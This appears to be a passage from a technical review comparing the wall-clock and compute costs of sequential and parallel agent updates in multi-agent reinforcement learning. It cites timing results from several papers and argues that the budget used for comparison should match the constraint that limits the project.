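The overhead of sequential updates can be far larger. On a simulated warehouse task with four agents, *ACPO* reports 6 hours for MAPPO and 32 for HAPPO. Its own method took 19 hours despite updating all agents together, so running time depends on more than update order. Offline training learns from a fixed set of records and spends no time sampling, so any time added by sequential updates is a larger share of the total. In *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization* (2024), a method that updates agents in turn took between 1.2 and 3 times as long as another offline method on four StarCraft maps.

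Even with a single learner, the ranking of algorithms can reverse when the budget is measured in wall-clock time instead of samples. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), PPO often reached good performance sooner than two more sample-efficient methods because it gathered experience from 2,048 simulators in parallel. Luke and colleagues compared their coevolution schedules at equal numbers of samples. They note that parallel updates make better use of parallel hardware, so a comparison at equal wall-clock time would probably have favoured parallel updates more.

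The right budget for comparing the schedules is the one that limits the project. This is usually samples when training on physical robots, computation when renting processors, and time when working to a deadline. Someone who logs all three during every run can compare the schedules on each budget without retraining, if the runs are long enough and each schedule has had the same number of tuning trials.
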